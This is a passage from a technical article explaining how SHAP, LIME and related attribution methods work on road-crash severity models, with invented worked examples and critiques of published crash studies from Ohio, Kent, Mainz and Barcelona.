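| Model adds to the log-odds | Interventional: speed limit | Interventional: rural road | Conditional: speed limit | Conditional: rural road |
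|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for a 60 mph limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 for a rural road | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional values show which column each model uses. The conditional values are the same for all three models, because they depend only on what the models predict for crashes that occur. They give half the credit to a column that the first two models don't use. That doesn't violate missingness, because learning that a road is rural changes the conditional payoff even if the model doesn't use road type.

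Researchers have argued about this choice for years, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as controversial. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then suggested treating features as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that this supposed approximation is the correct definition and that attempts to "improve" it are misguided.

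The interventional version, however, relies on predictions for cases the model's training data doesn't cover. In the example above, it needs predictions for rural roads with a 30 mph limit, which do not exist in the region. The three additive models give sensible numbers there, but a tree ensemble's output for such a road could be almost anything. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, since the conditional version avoids these impossible crashes but requires the analyst to model how all the features depend on one another. That is hard with crash records because few background crashes, if any, will match a given crash on 15 fixed features at once, so the analyst has to fit another model to estimate the averages.

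*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. Interventional values suit analysts who want to know how a classifier uses its inputs, for example to check whether it depends on a badly recorded field, while conditional values suit those who want to know which recorded facts go along with a high predicted severity, whether or not the model uses them directly. Road-safety papers often don't say which they mean. For example, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain random forests trained on crashes in Kent in *Resilient road safety modeling through spatially disaggregated explainable AI*. They give the Shapley formula and define v(S) as "the model output based on features in S", which could describe either version.

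The word "interventional" can also mislead, because the intervention changes the numbers going into the model, not anything on the road (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

### The baseline and the background crashes

Every SHAP value is a comparison with the background, so a different background gives different values. The simplest case is a logistic regression, where the interventional SHAP value on the log-odds scale is

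φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ over the background)

In the first section's invented regression, an unbelted driver adds 1.5 to the log-odds. If 10 percent of the background drivers are unbelted, an unbelted driver gets a SHAP value of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and a belted driver gets 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15. If half are unbelted, the values are 0.75 and −0.75. The coefficient is the same, but a missing belt is less unusual, so it accounts for less of the difference from the average.

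When features interact, even the order of the factors can change. Consider an unbelted driver at 60 mph in the full two-tree model, and compare the previous section's town, where 10 percent of crashes happen at that speed, with its rural county, where 50 percent do. Suppose that 90 percent of drivers wear belts at every speed in both places.

| Background | Baseline log-odds | SHAP value of speed | SHAP value of no belt | Log-odds for this crash |
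|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | −4.71 | 1.44 | 1.31 | −1.95 |
| Rural county | −4.35 | 0.73 | 1.67 | −1.95 |

Speed is the leading factor when the analyst compares the crash with town crashes, and the missing belt is the leading factor when the analyst compares it with rural ones. Both answers are correct, because the driver's speed of 60 mph was much higher than that of most drivers in the town but not unusual in the county. Readers of a report on this crash therefore need to know the background crashes as well as the two SHAP values.

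An analyst might prefer to compare a crash with one reference crash instead of many, but the reference is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the reference has zero in every column. For the same person, being male gets a share of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if they code men as 1. Using the average of every column avoids this problem but creates a reference person who is half male and half female, like the crash with 2.78 lanes that Jamal and Umer used as their starting point. A background made of real crashes avoids both problems. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that the resulting values are the averages of those the analyst would get by comparing the crash with each background crash separately.

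### Log-odds are not percentage points

The shares for the invented crash were in units of probability, so 0.168 meant 16.8 percentage points. Many published SHAP values are on the log-odds scale instead. By default, the SHAP software explains the raw output of a tree ensemble. That output is a log-odds for a two-class XGBoost or LightGBM model and a probability for a random forest from the Python library scikit-learn. A value of 0.15 is therefore modest in an XGBoost chart but large in a random forest chart.

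We can rework the invented crash example on the log-odds scale by converting each of the eight risks to log-odds before applying the Shapley formula. This assumes that the background is one reference crash, so that each risk is a single prediction.

| | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| High speed | +0.153 | +0.86 |
| No belt | +0.168 | +0.95 |
| Night | +0.038 | +0.22 |
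| Prediction | 0.46 | −0.16 |

Like a regression coefficient, the 0.86 for speed does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding it to the baseline raises the predicted probability by 11 points, while subtracting it from the final prediction lowers the probability by nearly 20. To get a probability, an analyst has to add the baseline and all the shares, then convert the total.

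Here the belt comes first on both scales, but that isn't guaranteed. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out the SHAP values of a logistic regression with two independent features for its log-odds, its probability and its final yes-or-no decision. They found cases where the three sets of values differ on which feature matters most, and even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

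The baseline also differs between the log-odds and probability scales. Suppose half of the background crashes have log-odds of −4 and the other half −2. The average log-odds is −3, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7 percent, but the average risk is 6.9 percent because the riskier half pulls it up. A crash with log-odds of −3 is average on the log-odds scale, so its SHAP values there sum to zero. On the probability scale they sum to −2.1 percentage points, as if its features made it safer than usual. Severe crashes are rare, so most of a crash model's predictions fall in this range, where the relation between log-odds and probability is curved.

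### How software computes the shares

The three-feature crash needed eight payoffs. With 30 features there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and if each payoff averages over 100 background crashes, one explanation takes 107 billion predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Analysts either estimate the values or use a method designed for one kind of model.

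**LIME**, the main alternative to SHAP, avoids the problem by explaining a single prediction with a small, readable model that is accurate only near that case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The software generates altered copies of the crash, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. A penalty keeps the number of features small, and the remaining coefficients are the explanation.

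LIME's coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood it uses around the crash. In the two-tree model, all the speed thresholds are at 50 mph or below. For an unbelted driver at 60 mph, a neighbourhood from 55 to 65 mph gives speed a coefficient of zero, because the prediction is the same throughout. A neighbourhood that reaches down to 40 mph gives speed a positive coefficient. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise concludes that LIME's procedure involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The coefficients are still useful for seeing how the prediction would respond to small changes in this crash, but they don't have to add up to the prediction.

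**KernelSHAP** turns LIME into a method for estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear model has the same form as SHAP, a constant plus one number for each feature, and asked which weights would make the two agree. They proved that, with no penalty, a coalition with k of M features fixed must get the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the baseline and the prediction.

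For the invented crash, an ordinary least-squares fit to the eight payoffs, with equal weights, gives 0.1525 for speed, 0.1675 for the missing belt and 0.0375 for night. These are close to the SHAP values, but the constant is 0.06 instead of 0.10, and the total is 0.4175 instead of 0.46. If the fit has to match 0.10 and 0.46 exactly, and the other six coalitions are weighted equally (for three features, the formula gives each of them 1/3), it gives the SHAP values of 0.153, 0.168 and 0.038.

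With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. The weights favour coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, where the contribution of one feature is easiest to see. With 30 features, the sample contains almost eight times as many coalitions that fix one feature as coalitions that fix 15. The method works with any model, including neural networks, but its results vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on XGBoost models. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its opposite came closest to the exact answer on datasets with 10 and 79 features, while other methods did better with 280 features. Most crash tables have feature counts in the smaller range. For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes shares of the prediction backwards through the layers, which is much faster but only approximate.

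TreeSHAP, from Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, computes exact SHAP values for tree ensembles. A feature's SHAP value for a sum of trees is the sum of its SHAP values for each tree, so the algorithm can treat the trees separately. Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a crash ends up there. The algorithm moves down each tree once, tracking what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach each branch, instead of going through the coalitions one by one.

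For T trees with L leaves and a maximum depth of D, TreeSHAP takes on the order of T × L × D² steps, compared with T × L × M × 2ᴹ for checking every coalition of M features. With 400 trees, 256 leaves, a depth of eight and 30 features, that is about 6.6 million steps instead of 3.3 million billion. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that, for records of 3,939 kidney patients with 333 features, sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for stable SHAP values and more than three years for stable interaction values. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, and it is fast enough for road-safety analysts to explain every crash in a large dataset instead of a few examples.

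TreeSHAP calculates the division exactly, and it comes in more than one version. The interventional version uses background data supplied by the analyst, and the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a feature whose value is left open, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training crashes went each way.

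The path-dependent version only approximates the conditional one, as Tree A shows. When the belt is open, the algorithm uses the 20 percent of fast drivers who were unbelted, which is the correct conditional figure. When speed is open, the correct figure is the 40 percent of unbelted drivers who were fast. The algorithm instead uses the 20 percent of all drivers who were fast, because the tree splits on speed before it reaches the belt. The resulting SHAP values, 1.09 for speed and 0.53 for the missing belt, match neither column of the earlier table. Kumar and colleagues also point out that this version cannot give credit to a feature that the trees never use, although a true conditional value can.

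Since version 0.47, the software by default uses the interventional method if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. A paper that reports only that it used TreeSHAP may therefore have used either method. When the model's raw output is a log-odds, only the interventional method can give SHAP values on the probability scale.

The choice matters even more after resampling. Ye and colleagues used a variant of SMOTE to make the classes in their training data equal in size. For a forest trained this way, the path-dependent version would include the artificial crashes in the background, so the baseline would be close to one third for each of the three injury grades. Every share would then be relative to a baseline in which about a third of injury crashes are fatal. An analyst can avoid this by giving the software a background of real crashes in their natural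 proportions.

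## From single crashes to rankings, maps and groups of similar crashes

Explaining every crash in a dataset produces a table as long as the crash records, with a SHAP value for each feature of each crash. To rank the features, most analysts use the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP values with the signs removed:

importance of feature j = (|φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|) / n

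Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for crash i, and n is the number of crashes. We take absolute values because each SHAP value is a departure from an average, so the positive and negative values would otherwise mostly cancel.

The ranking can differ from the explanation of a single crash. In the rural county of the two-tree model, speed ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.42 on the log-odds scale, and the seat belt ranks second, with 0.27. Yet for an unbelted driver at 60 mph, the missing belt has a SHAP value of 1.67 and speed has 0.73. The belt ranks second because 90 percent of the county's drivers wore one, and for them its SHAP value is never larger than 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data, where blood protein had little effect on predicted mortality overall but was among the most important features for some individuals.

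### Reading summary and dependence plots

A bar chart of mean absolute values leaves out the direction of each effect and how it varies between crashes. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced two plots that show both.

A **summary plot**, often called a beeswarm plot, has one row per feature, usually with the highest-ranked feature at the top. Each dot in a row is one crash. Its horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that crash, and its colour runs from blue for a low feature value to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many crashes have similar SHAP values. If the missing-belt feature is coded 1 for unbelted drivers and 0 for the rest, its row for the rural county has a dense blue pile just left of zero and a thin scatter of red dots between 0.86 and 1.67. Unlike the bar of 0.27, this row shows that a missing belt is uncommon,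 always raises the prediction, and raises it by very different amounts.

The colours only make sense for features with a natural order. If a police form codes a rear-end collision as 2 and a turning collision as 3, red doesn't mean "more" of anything.

A **dependence plot** covers one feature. The horizontal axis is the feature's value, the vertical axis is its SHAP value, and each crash is again a dot. For speed in the rural county, the dots fall at these heights:

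| Speed | SHAP value of speed, belted driver | SHAP value of speed, unbelted driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | −0.41 | −0.96 |
| 40 mph | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| 60 mph | +0.38 | +0.73 |

The dots rise from left to right, so the model associates higher speeds with more severe crashes. Dots at the same speed are spread vertically because the effect of speed in the model depends on belt use. If a boosted-tree model uses a feature without interactions, there is no such spread. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that the dependence plot then matches the partial dependence plot except for a vertical shift.

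That shift makes the zero line easy to misread, because its position depends on the background crashes. The differences between speeds are more informative than whether a dot falls above or below the line.

### What ranked first in Ohio

In their Ohio study, one of the largest applications of these methods to crash records, Castellani and colleagues predicted severe injuries from 2.3 million vehicle records. They removed post-crash variables, such as the number of deaths, and kept 62 features. One-hot encoding, which turns each category into its own yes/no column, expanded these to about 4,000 columns, including 412 for vehicle make alone.

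To find the features that mattered consistently, the researchers drew four samples of about 55,000 vehicles each. In each sample, automated software compared 737 combinations of feature selection, model type and settings. Ridge logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients, performed best in three samples and a random forest in the fourth. The researchers kept the 17 features that the software had selected in at least three samples. They trained a final ridge model on the combined 220,000 records and tested it on the remaining two million or so. Its ROC-AUC was 0.849 on the test data and 0.856 on the training data, so the model had hardly overfitted.

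The most important feature by mean absolute SHAP value was whether the crash happened in a city, township or village. The posted speed limit and the contributing circumstance, such as following too closely, came next. The age of the youngest occupant, the vehicle's action before the crash and the vehicle's model year also ranked high. Alcohol, drugs and driver distraction ranked low.

The final model was a regression, so it already had a coefficient for every column. In a regression, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its average, so an analyst could calculate the whole ranking from the coefficients and the data. SHAP put a vehicle's age and a driver's sobriety on one scale and produced readable plots, but it couldn't reveal any structure that the regression lacked. A regression without interaction terms has no interactions on the log-odds scale.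 The mixed SHAP values for straight roads, which Castellani and colleagues interpret as a sign of complex interactions with other conditions, more likely arise because the columns for level and sloping straight roads have different coefficients.

### Why rare factors rank low

The low rank of alcohol follows partly from arithmetic. Take a yes/no feature that is present in a share p of crashes and has the coefficient β in a logistic regression. A crash with the feature gets a SHAP value of β(1 − p), and a crash without it gets −βp. The mean absolute value is therefore

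p × |β|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |β|p = 2|β|p(1 − p)

The factor 2p(1 − p) is largest when half of the crashes have the feature and shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rare. Police reported alcohol for 3.3 percent of the Ohio vehicles and drugs for 1.3 percent.

| Share of vehicles with the feature | Mean absolute SHAP value, all vehicles | Average size among vehicles with the feature |
|---|---|---|
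| 50% | 0.500 × \|β\| | 0.500 × \|β\| |
| 3.3% (alcohol) | 0.064 × \|β\| | 0.967 × \|β\| |
| 1.3% (drugs) | 0.026 × \|β\| | 0.987 × \|β\| |

To rank level with a feature present in half of the vehicles, alcohol would need a coefficient almost eight times as large as that feature's. For example, if alcohol tripled the odds of a severe outcome, it would tie with a common feature that raised the odds by only 15 percent. A low-ranked feature can therefore still have a strong effect. Castellani and colleagues' summary plot supports this, since its few red dots for alcohol and drugs lie well to the right of zero.

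The researchers mention the low prevalence of impairment as a possible reason for its ranking. But they conclude that the findings, including the low importance of impairment, reinforce the Safe System Approach, a road-safety strategy that puts road design, speed management and vehicle safety ahead of individual fault. There may be good reasons for that strategy, but this ranking doesn't support it, because a strong effect of alcohol could produce the same result. Reporting the third column of the table next to the second would have made this clear. The mean absolute value measures how much a feature contributes to differences between predictions across all crashes, while the third column measures how much it matters when it is present.

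### Three ages and a choice about categories

Three of the 17 Ohio features are the driver's age, the average age of all occupants and the age of the youngest occupant. The SHAP plots show higher predicted severity for vehicles whose youngest occupant is older, and a similar but weaker pattern for the average age. Older drivers, however, get lower predictions. Castellani and colleagues suggest that young drivers are more reckless.

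The three age columns overlap too much for that reading. Ohio vehicles carried an average of 1.35 people, and since each carried at least one, at least 65 percent must have carried only a driver. For a lone driver, all three ages are the same, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. Suppose the coefficients are 0.020 for the youngest occupant's age, 0.005 for the average age and −0.010 for the driver's age. Each additional year then raises a lone driver's log-odds by 0.015, so a lone 70-year-old scores 0.75 higher than a lone 20-year-old, even though the coefficient for the driver's age is negative.

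The negative coefficient describes a much narrower comparison, between vehicles with the same youngest and average ages but drivers of different ages. For a car carrying people aged 10, 20 and 45, the invented coefficients give a prediction 0.25 lower if the 45-year-old drives than if the 20-year-old does. That difference may well reflect safer driving by parents, but it is weak evidence about young drivers in general, and most vehicles in the data don't allow this comparison.

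The researchers also had to score categorical features that one-hot encoding had split into many columns. They gave each feature the mean absolute SHAP value of its most influential level. In *Analysis of Semi-Global Factors Influencing the Prediction of Crash Severity*, a study of the German city of Mainz, Frank, Roussel and Böhm (2025) instead summed the SHAP values of all the feature's columns for each crash, then averaged the absolute values of these sums.

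The choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose a regression includes four equally common junction types, two with a coefficient of 0.4 and two with −0.4. Each junction type's column has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.15, so junction type scores 0.15 under the Ohio rule. It scores 0.40 under the Mainz rule, because every crash has a total of either 0.4 or −0.4. A yes/no feature that is present in half of the crashes, with a coefficient of 0.5, scores 0.25 under either rule, so it ranks above junction type under the Ohio rule but below it under the Mainz rule. Location came first in Ohio even though the rule can understate categorical features. Other features with many levels, such as driver condition or distraction, may have ranked too low.

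The Ohio plots also omit any level that scores less than 40 percent of the top level in its category. By the formula for rare factors, a level found in 1 percent of vehicles that nearly triples the odds scores 0.0198. If the top level occurs in half of the vehicles and raises the odds by about 10 percent, it scores 0.05. The cut-off is then 0.02, so the plot omits the rare level even though it is more dangerous.

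### One ranking for each injury class

A classifier with several injury grades gives a probability for each, so every feature of every crash has one SHAP value per grade, and feature rankings can differ between grades. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, used 14 features and three injury classes to study 1,477 crashes involving automated driving systems that companies had reported to the US road-safety regulator. The last row of the table gives the largest differences in average predicted probability they found for individual features in each class.

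| | No injury | Minor injury | Moderate injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,336 | 109 | 32 |
| First-ranked feature | Movement of the other party | Movement of the other party | Posted speed limit |
| Example of a pattern | 59% if the other party was a pedestrian, cyclist or similar; above 91% for heavy vehicles and fixed objects | 39% if the other party was a pedestrian, cyclist or similar; 13.5% on average | About 1.0% at limits up to 35 mph; 2.7% at 50 mph or more |

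The speed limit ranks first for the worst crashes, but an analyst who looked only at the first two columns would conclude that it hardly matters and that the type of encounter determines severity. Averaging over the three classes would probably hide this, because the SHAP values for the rare class are much smaller than the others. A higher speed limit nearly triples the predicted probability of a moderate or worse injury, but this adds less than two percentage points, whereas the presence of a pedestrian or cyclist changes the probability of no injury by more than 30 points.

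Li and colleagues conclude that tests of routine crash avoidance should focus on how well the vehicle handles other road users' movements, while efforts to prevent serious injuries should also cover higher-speed roads. The first recommendation has stronger evidence because only 32 crashes were in the worst class, with about ten in each test set, and the model never labelled one correctly. Its recall averaged over the three classes was 0.377, compared with 0.333 for a model that labels every crash "no injury". The researchers treat the speed pattern as evidence about predicted probabilities, not as proof that the model can identify severe crashes.

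### Separate models for town and country

Planners also want to know whether the important factors differ from place to place. Ye and colleagues split their Kent data into 13,616 urban and 13,246 rural records, trained a separate random forest on each and ranked the features by SHAP values.

| Rank | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day of the week | Speed limit |
| 2 | Vehicle manoeuvre | Day of the week |
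| 3 | Vehicle type | Vehicle manoeuvre |
| 4 | Junction type | Vehicle type |
| 5 | Daylight saving time | Light conditions |
| 9 | Speed limit | Junction type |

The two lists led to different recommendations. For towns, Ye and colleagues propose separate signal phases and lanes for right-turning traffic, which in Britain has to cross the oncoming lanes. For rural roads, they propose lower speeds on dangerous stretches, solar-powered lighting at bends and junctions, and measures against illegal overtaking. A single model for the whole county might have ranked the speed limit in the middle of the list and hidden this difference.

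However, a feature's rank depends on how much it varies as well as on its effect. In a regression, a numerical feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times its average distance from the mean. Suppose that 85 percent of urban crashes happen on 30 mph roads and the rest on 40 mph roads, while rural crashes are split evenly between 30 and 60 mph roads. The average distance from the mean is then 2.55 mph for urban crashes and 15 mph for rural ones. Even if an extra mile per hour had the same effect in both places, the speed limit would score almost six times as high in the rural model. Its ninth place in urban Kent may therefore mean only that urban speed limits are similar, and is not evidence that speed is a minor issue in towns.

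Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between them are. Day of the week is second on the rural list, yet Ye and colleagues describe its rural effect as relatively minor compared with its urban one. Publishing the mean absolute values alongside the ranks would show planners how far second place is behind first.

### A map of explanations for Mainz

Frank and colleagues used a single model and split its explanations into groups instead. They trained XGBoost on German crashes from 2016 to 2022, leaving out Mainz, and calculated 136,968 SHAP values for 878 crashes in the city. In their dashboard, clicking on a district on a map of the city opens a table of actual against predicted severity, and clicking on a cell of that table ranks the features for the crashes in that cell. A user can see, for example, which features led the model to label minor crashes in one district as serious.

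Separating correct from incorrect predictions addresses a weakness of ordinary rankings, which average over both. In one district, the bar chart for minor crashes that the model had labelled serious listed motorcycle involvement among the influential features but didn't show whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability of serious injury. A summary plot of the same crashes showed that a motorcycle raised that probability, while the absence of one lowered it only slightly. For a single crash, the dashboard replaces the numbers with up or down arrows and gives the strongest features a double arrow.

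A planner can use such a tool to decide which predictions to distrust, but it is less useful for finding dangerous places. After rebalancing, the model identified three of the four fatal crashes in Mainz but also labelled 115 less serious ones as fatal, so a ranking for correctly predicted fatal crashes would be based on three crashes in the whole city. The public German data do not record drivers' age or alcohol use, so neither can appear in any explanation. Frank and colleagues also warn that users without a background in machine learning may mistake the arrows for real-world causes, and that the dashboard does not make the difference clear enough.

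### Ten kinds of crash in Barcelona

Crashes in one district need not have much in common, though district boundaries are a convenient way to group them. In *Supervised clustering using SOM for severity-based pattern detection in urban traffic crashes*, Bermúdez, Morillo and Salazar (2026) grouped 27,721 Barcelona injury crashes from 2017 to 2019 by their explanations rather than by district. Of these crashes, 2.5 percent caused death or serious injury.

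Clustering algorithms group similar cases, so the result depends on how similarity is measured. An algorithm working on the raw crash records would give equal weight to whether a crash happened on a weekend and whether it knocked down a pedestrian, because each is a difference in one field. Replacing each field with its SHAP value expresses every difference in units of predicted severity. In the Barcelona model, knocking down a pedestrian raised the average predicted probability by about 30 percentage points, so it separates crashes much more than the day of the week does.

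Bermúdez and colleagues trained a random forest, calculated SHAP values for the test crashes, and fitted a self-organising map to those values. The map is a grid in which each cell holds a typical set of SHAP values. The algorithm assigns each crash to the cell with the closest values and keeps similar cells next to each other. A second algorithm merged the 28 cells into ten groups, and a decision tree described each group in terms of the original fields. Several of these groups led to specific proposals.

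| Group | What the records show | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive speed | Many at night and on fast roads | Speed controls at those times and places |
| Alcohol | More often on weekend nights | Stronger measures against drink-driving |
| Impacts with fixed objects | Among the highest shares of severe crashes | Moving the objects, better lighting |
| Bicycle collisions | Severe about three times as often with motorised two-wheelers as with light vehicles | Protected cycle lanes |
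| Heavy vehicles without light vehicles | Severe in 15.4% of cases where one hit a pedestrian and police blamed the pedestrian's behaviour | Restricting heavy vehicles, lower speeds and better crossings where many people walk |

This approach shows rare factors better than a ranking does. Police recorded excessive speed in only 0.5 percent of the crashes, so in a regression its mean absolute SHAP value would be about a hundredth of its coefficient, but the clustering put the speeding crashes in their own group. The groups still depend on what the police record. Bermúdez and colleagues note that speed is hard to establish in cities, and they ask whether the weekend pattern for alcohol reflects when the police do breath tests.

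The model behind the groups predicts severe crashes poorly. It identified 49.5 percent of them, and only 5.4 percent of the crashes it flagged were severe, about twice the overall rate. The researchers had trained it on data with most of the non-severe crashes removed, which raised the average predicted probability to 30 percent. The actual share of severe crashes in each group is better evidence than the predictions because it comes directly from police records. But some of these shares may rest on very few crashes. The 15.38 percent for pedestrians hit by heavy vehicles, for example, could be 2 severe crashes out of 13 or 4 out of 26. Bermúdez and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the same groups appear when the crashes are resampled. A city would need that check before spending money on the smaller groups.

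## How attribution reveals combinations of factors

Several of the Barcelona groups were combinations, such as a heavy vehicle hitting a pedestrian whose behaviour the police blamed. Combinations matter because one factor can change how much harm another does. A seat belt, for example, makes much more difference at 60 mph than at walking pace. One factor can even reverse the effect of another. *Enhancing Intelligent Transportation Safety with Explainable AI* (2025), a study of collisions at American rail crossings, cites an Indiana analysis by Morgan and Mannering in which wet and icy roads raised the risk of severe injury for women and older men but lowered it for younger men.

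A regression shows such a pattern only if the analyst adds a term for it, usually the product of the two factors. Suppose ice adds 0.4 to the log-odds for half the drivers and subtracts 0.4 for the other half. Without the extra term, the regression gives ice a coefficient near zero, and nothing in the table looks wrong. According to the rail-crossing study, finding interactions this way takes extensive trial and error. With 26 factors there are 325 pairs to try, and about 16 would pass a test at the 5 percent level even if none interacted.

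Tree ensembles learn combinations of factors without the analyst having to specify them, but ordinary SHAP values don't show the effects of those combinations separately. In the invented crash, high speed and a missing belt together added 12 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule divided the extra equally between them.

### Separating the joint part

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* proposed a way to report the joint part on its own. A SHAP interaction value is the part of a prediction credited to two features acting together, beyond their separate effects. For features i and j among n features, it is

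φᵢⱼ = sum over all coalitions S without i and j of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (n − 1)!) ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

The second bracket measures how much more feature i adds when j is fixed than when j is open. For speed and the missing belt, this is 0.40 − 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.12 when night is open and 0.46 − 0.22 − 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.13 when night is fixed. With three features, each case has a weight of 1/4, so the interaction value is (0.12 + 0.13)/4 = 0.0625. The 2 in the formula's denominator splits the joint effect equally, so speed and the missing belt each get 0.0625, for a total of 0.125.

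A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values. For speed, that is 0.153 − 0.0625 − 0.0125 = 0.078. The main effects and interaction values form a square table, with the main effects on the diagonal.

| | High speed | No belt | Night | Row total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 0.078 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.153 |
| No belt | 0.0625 | 0.098 | 0.0075 | 0.168 |
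| Night | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

Before rounding, the main effects sum to 0.195 and the three pairs to 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.015 = 0.165. Together they make up the 0.36 difference between this crash and the baseline, so the pairs account for almost half of it.

Speed's main effect is slightly less than the 0.08 that high speed adds to the baseline by itself, because the three factors together add one percentage point that no single factor or pair explains, and the formula spreads that point over the table. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several alternatives to this formula. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, gives speed exactly 0.08 and the speed-and-belt pair 0.123. An analyst who wants a separate entry for the three-way interaction can use the algorithm in *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), which computes interactions of any order for tree ensembles.

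The scale matters much more than the choice of index. On the probability scale, speed and the missing belt jointly account for 35 percent of the difference from the baseline. On the log-odds scale, with one reference crash as the background, they jointly account for 0.31 out of 2.04, or 15 percent. The first section's regression had no interaction between darkness and belts on the log-odds scale, yet on the probability scale the two together raised the risk by 3.7 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects.

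The joint effect of two factors also depends on which crashes are used as the background. For an unbelted driver at 60 mph in the two-tree model, the joint effect of speed and belt is 0.62 on the log-odds scale when the background is the rural county's crashes and 1.33 when it is the town's.

### Thresholds and scatter in dependence plots

In most crash studies, analysts look for combinations by eye in dependence plots, where vertical scatter indicates an interaction. They colour the dots by a second feature, and if the colours separate into layers, that feature probably accounts for the scatter. In the rural county, belted and unbelted drivers form two layers. Subtracting the interaction values merges them and leaves one height for each speed: −0.46 at 25 mph, −0.39 at 40 and 0.42 at 60.

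Those three heights also reveal a threshold. They barely differ between 25 and 40 mph, then jump at the third speed, because the model's upper speed split is at 50 mph. A regression with one speed coefficient would fit a straight line across all three speeds. *Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes* reports a similar threshold for age in 12,563 Florida crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, with the probability of injury rising sharply beyond 60. An analyst can easily check this finding by adding a separate column for people over 60 to a regression.

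A threshold appears as a larger jump in SHAP values between two neighbouring speeds than between others. A change of sign alone does not show a threshold, because the SHAP values of a feature with a linear effect also cross zero.

Scatter can also mislead. An ensemble of deep trees fits some noise as interactions, so the dots will spread a little even if no factors truly combine.

### One number for a pair

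Friedman and Popescu proposed an older measure, now called the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It uses partial dependence, which an analyst can also calculate for two features at once. If speed and belt do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of the two separate ones. The H-statistic measures the departure from that sum:

H² = sum of [PD(speed, belt) − PD(speed) − PD(belt)]² / sum of PD(speed, belt)²

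The sums run over all crashes, and each partial dependence is first shifted to average zero. In the rural county, H² is 0.11, so adding the separate effects leaves 11 percent of the variation in the joint effect unexplained.

The H-statistic gives one unsigned number for the whole dataset, whereas SHAP gives an interaction value for each crash. In the same county, the interaction value for speed and belt use is +0.62 for an unbelted driver at 60 mph and −1.00 for an unbelted driver at 25 mph, because a missing belt matters less than usual at low speed. An engineer deciding where to enforce belt use would need to know this difference, which the H-statistic of 0.11 does not show.

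H is also unreliable for weak features because it is a ratio. When two variables hardly matter, both sums are tiny and their ratio can be large by chance (*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, 2020). In a simulated example from *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H missed the one true interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant variables highest. There is also no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can even exceed 1.

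### What crash studies have found

*Deciphering the Crash Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Explainable AI* (2026) trained LightGBM on 1,278 crashes involving automated vehicles, 15.3 percent of which caused severe injury or death, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.797. Its dependence plots link higher mileage to more severe crashes when consumers operate the vehicle, but to less severe ones when companies are testing it. They also link speed to severity more strongly for vehicles going straight than for turning vehicles. The paper urges caution about the turning result and suggests that automated vehicles may turn fast only where conflicts are rare, such as on ramps.

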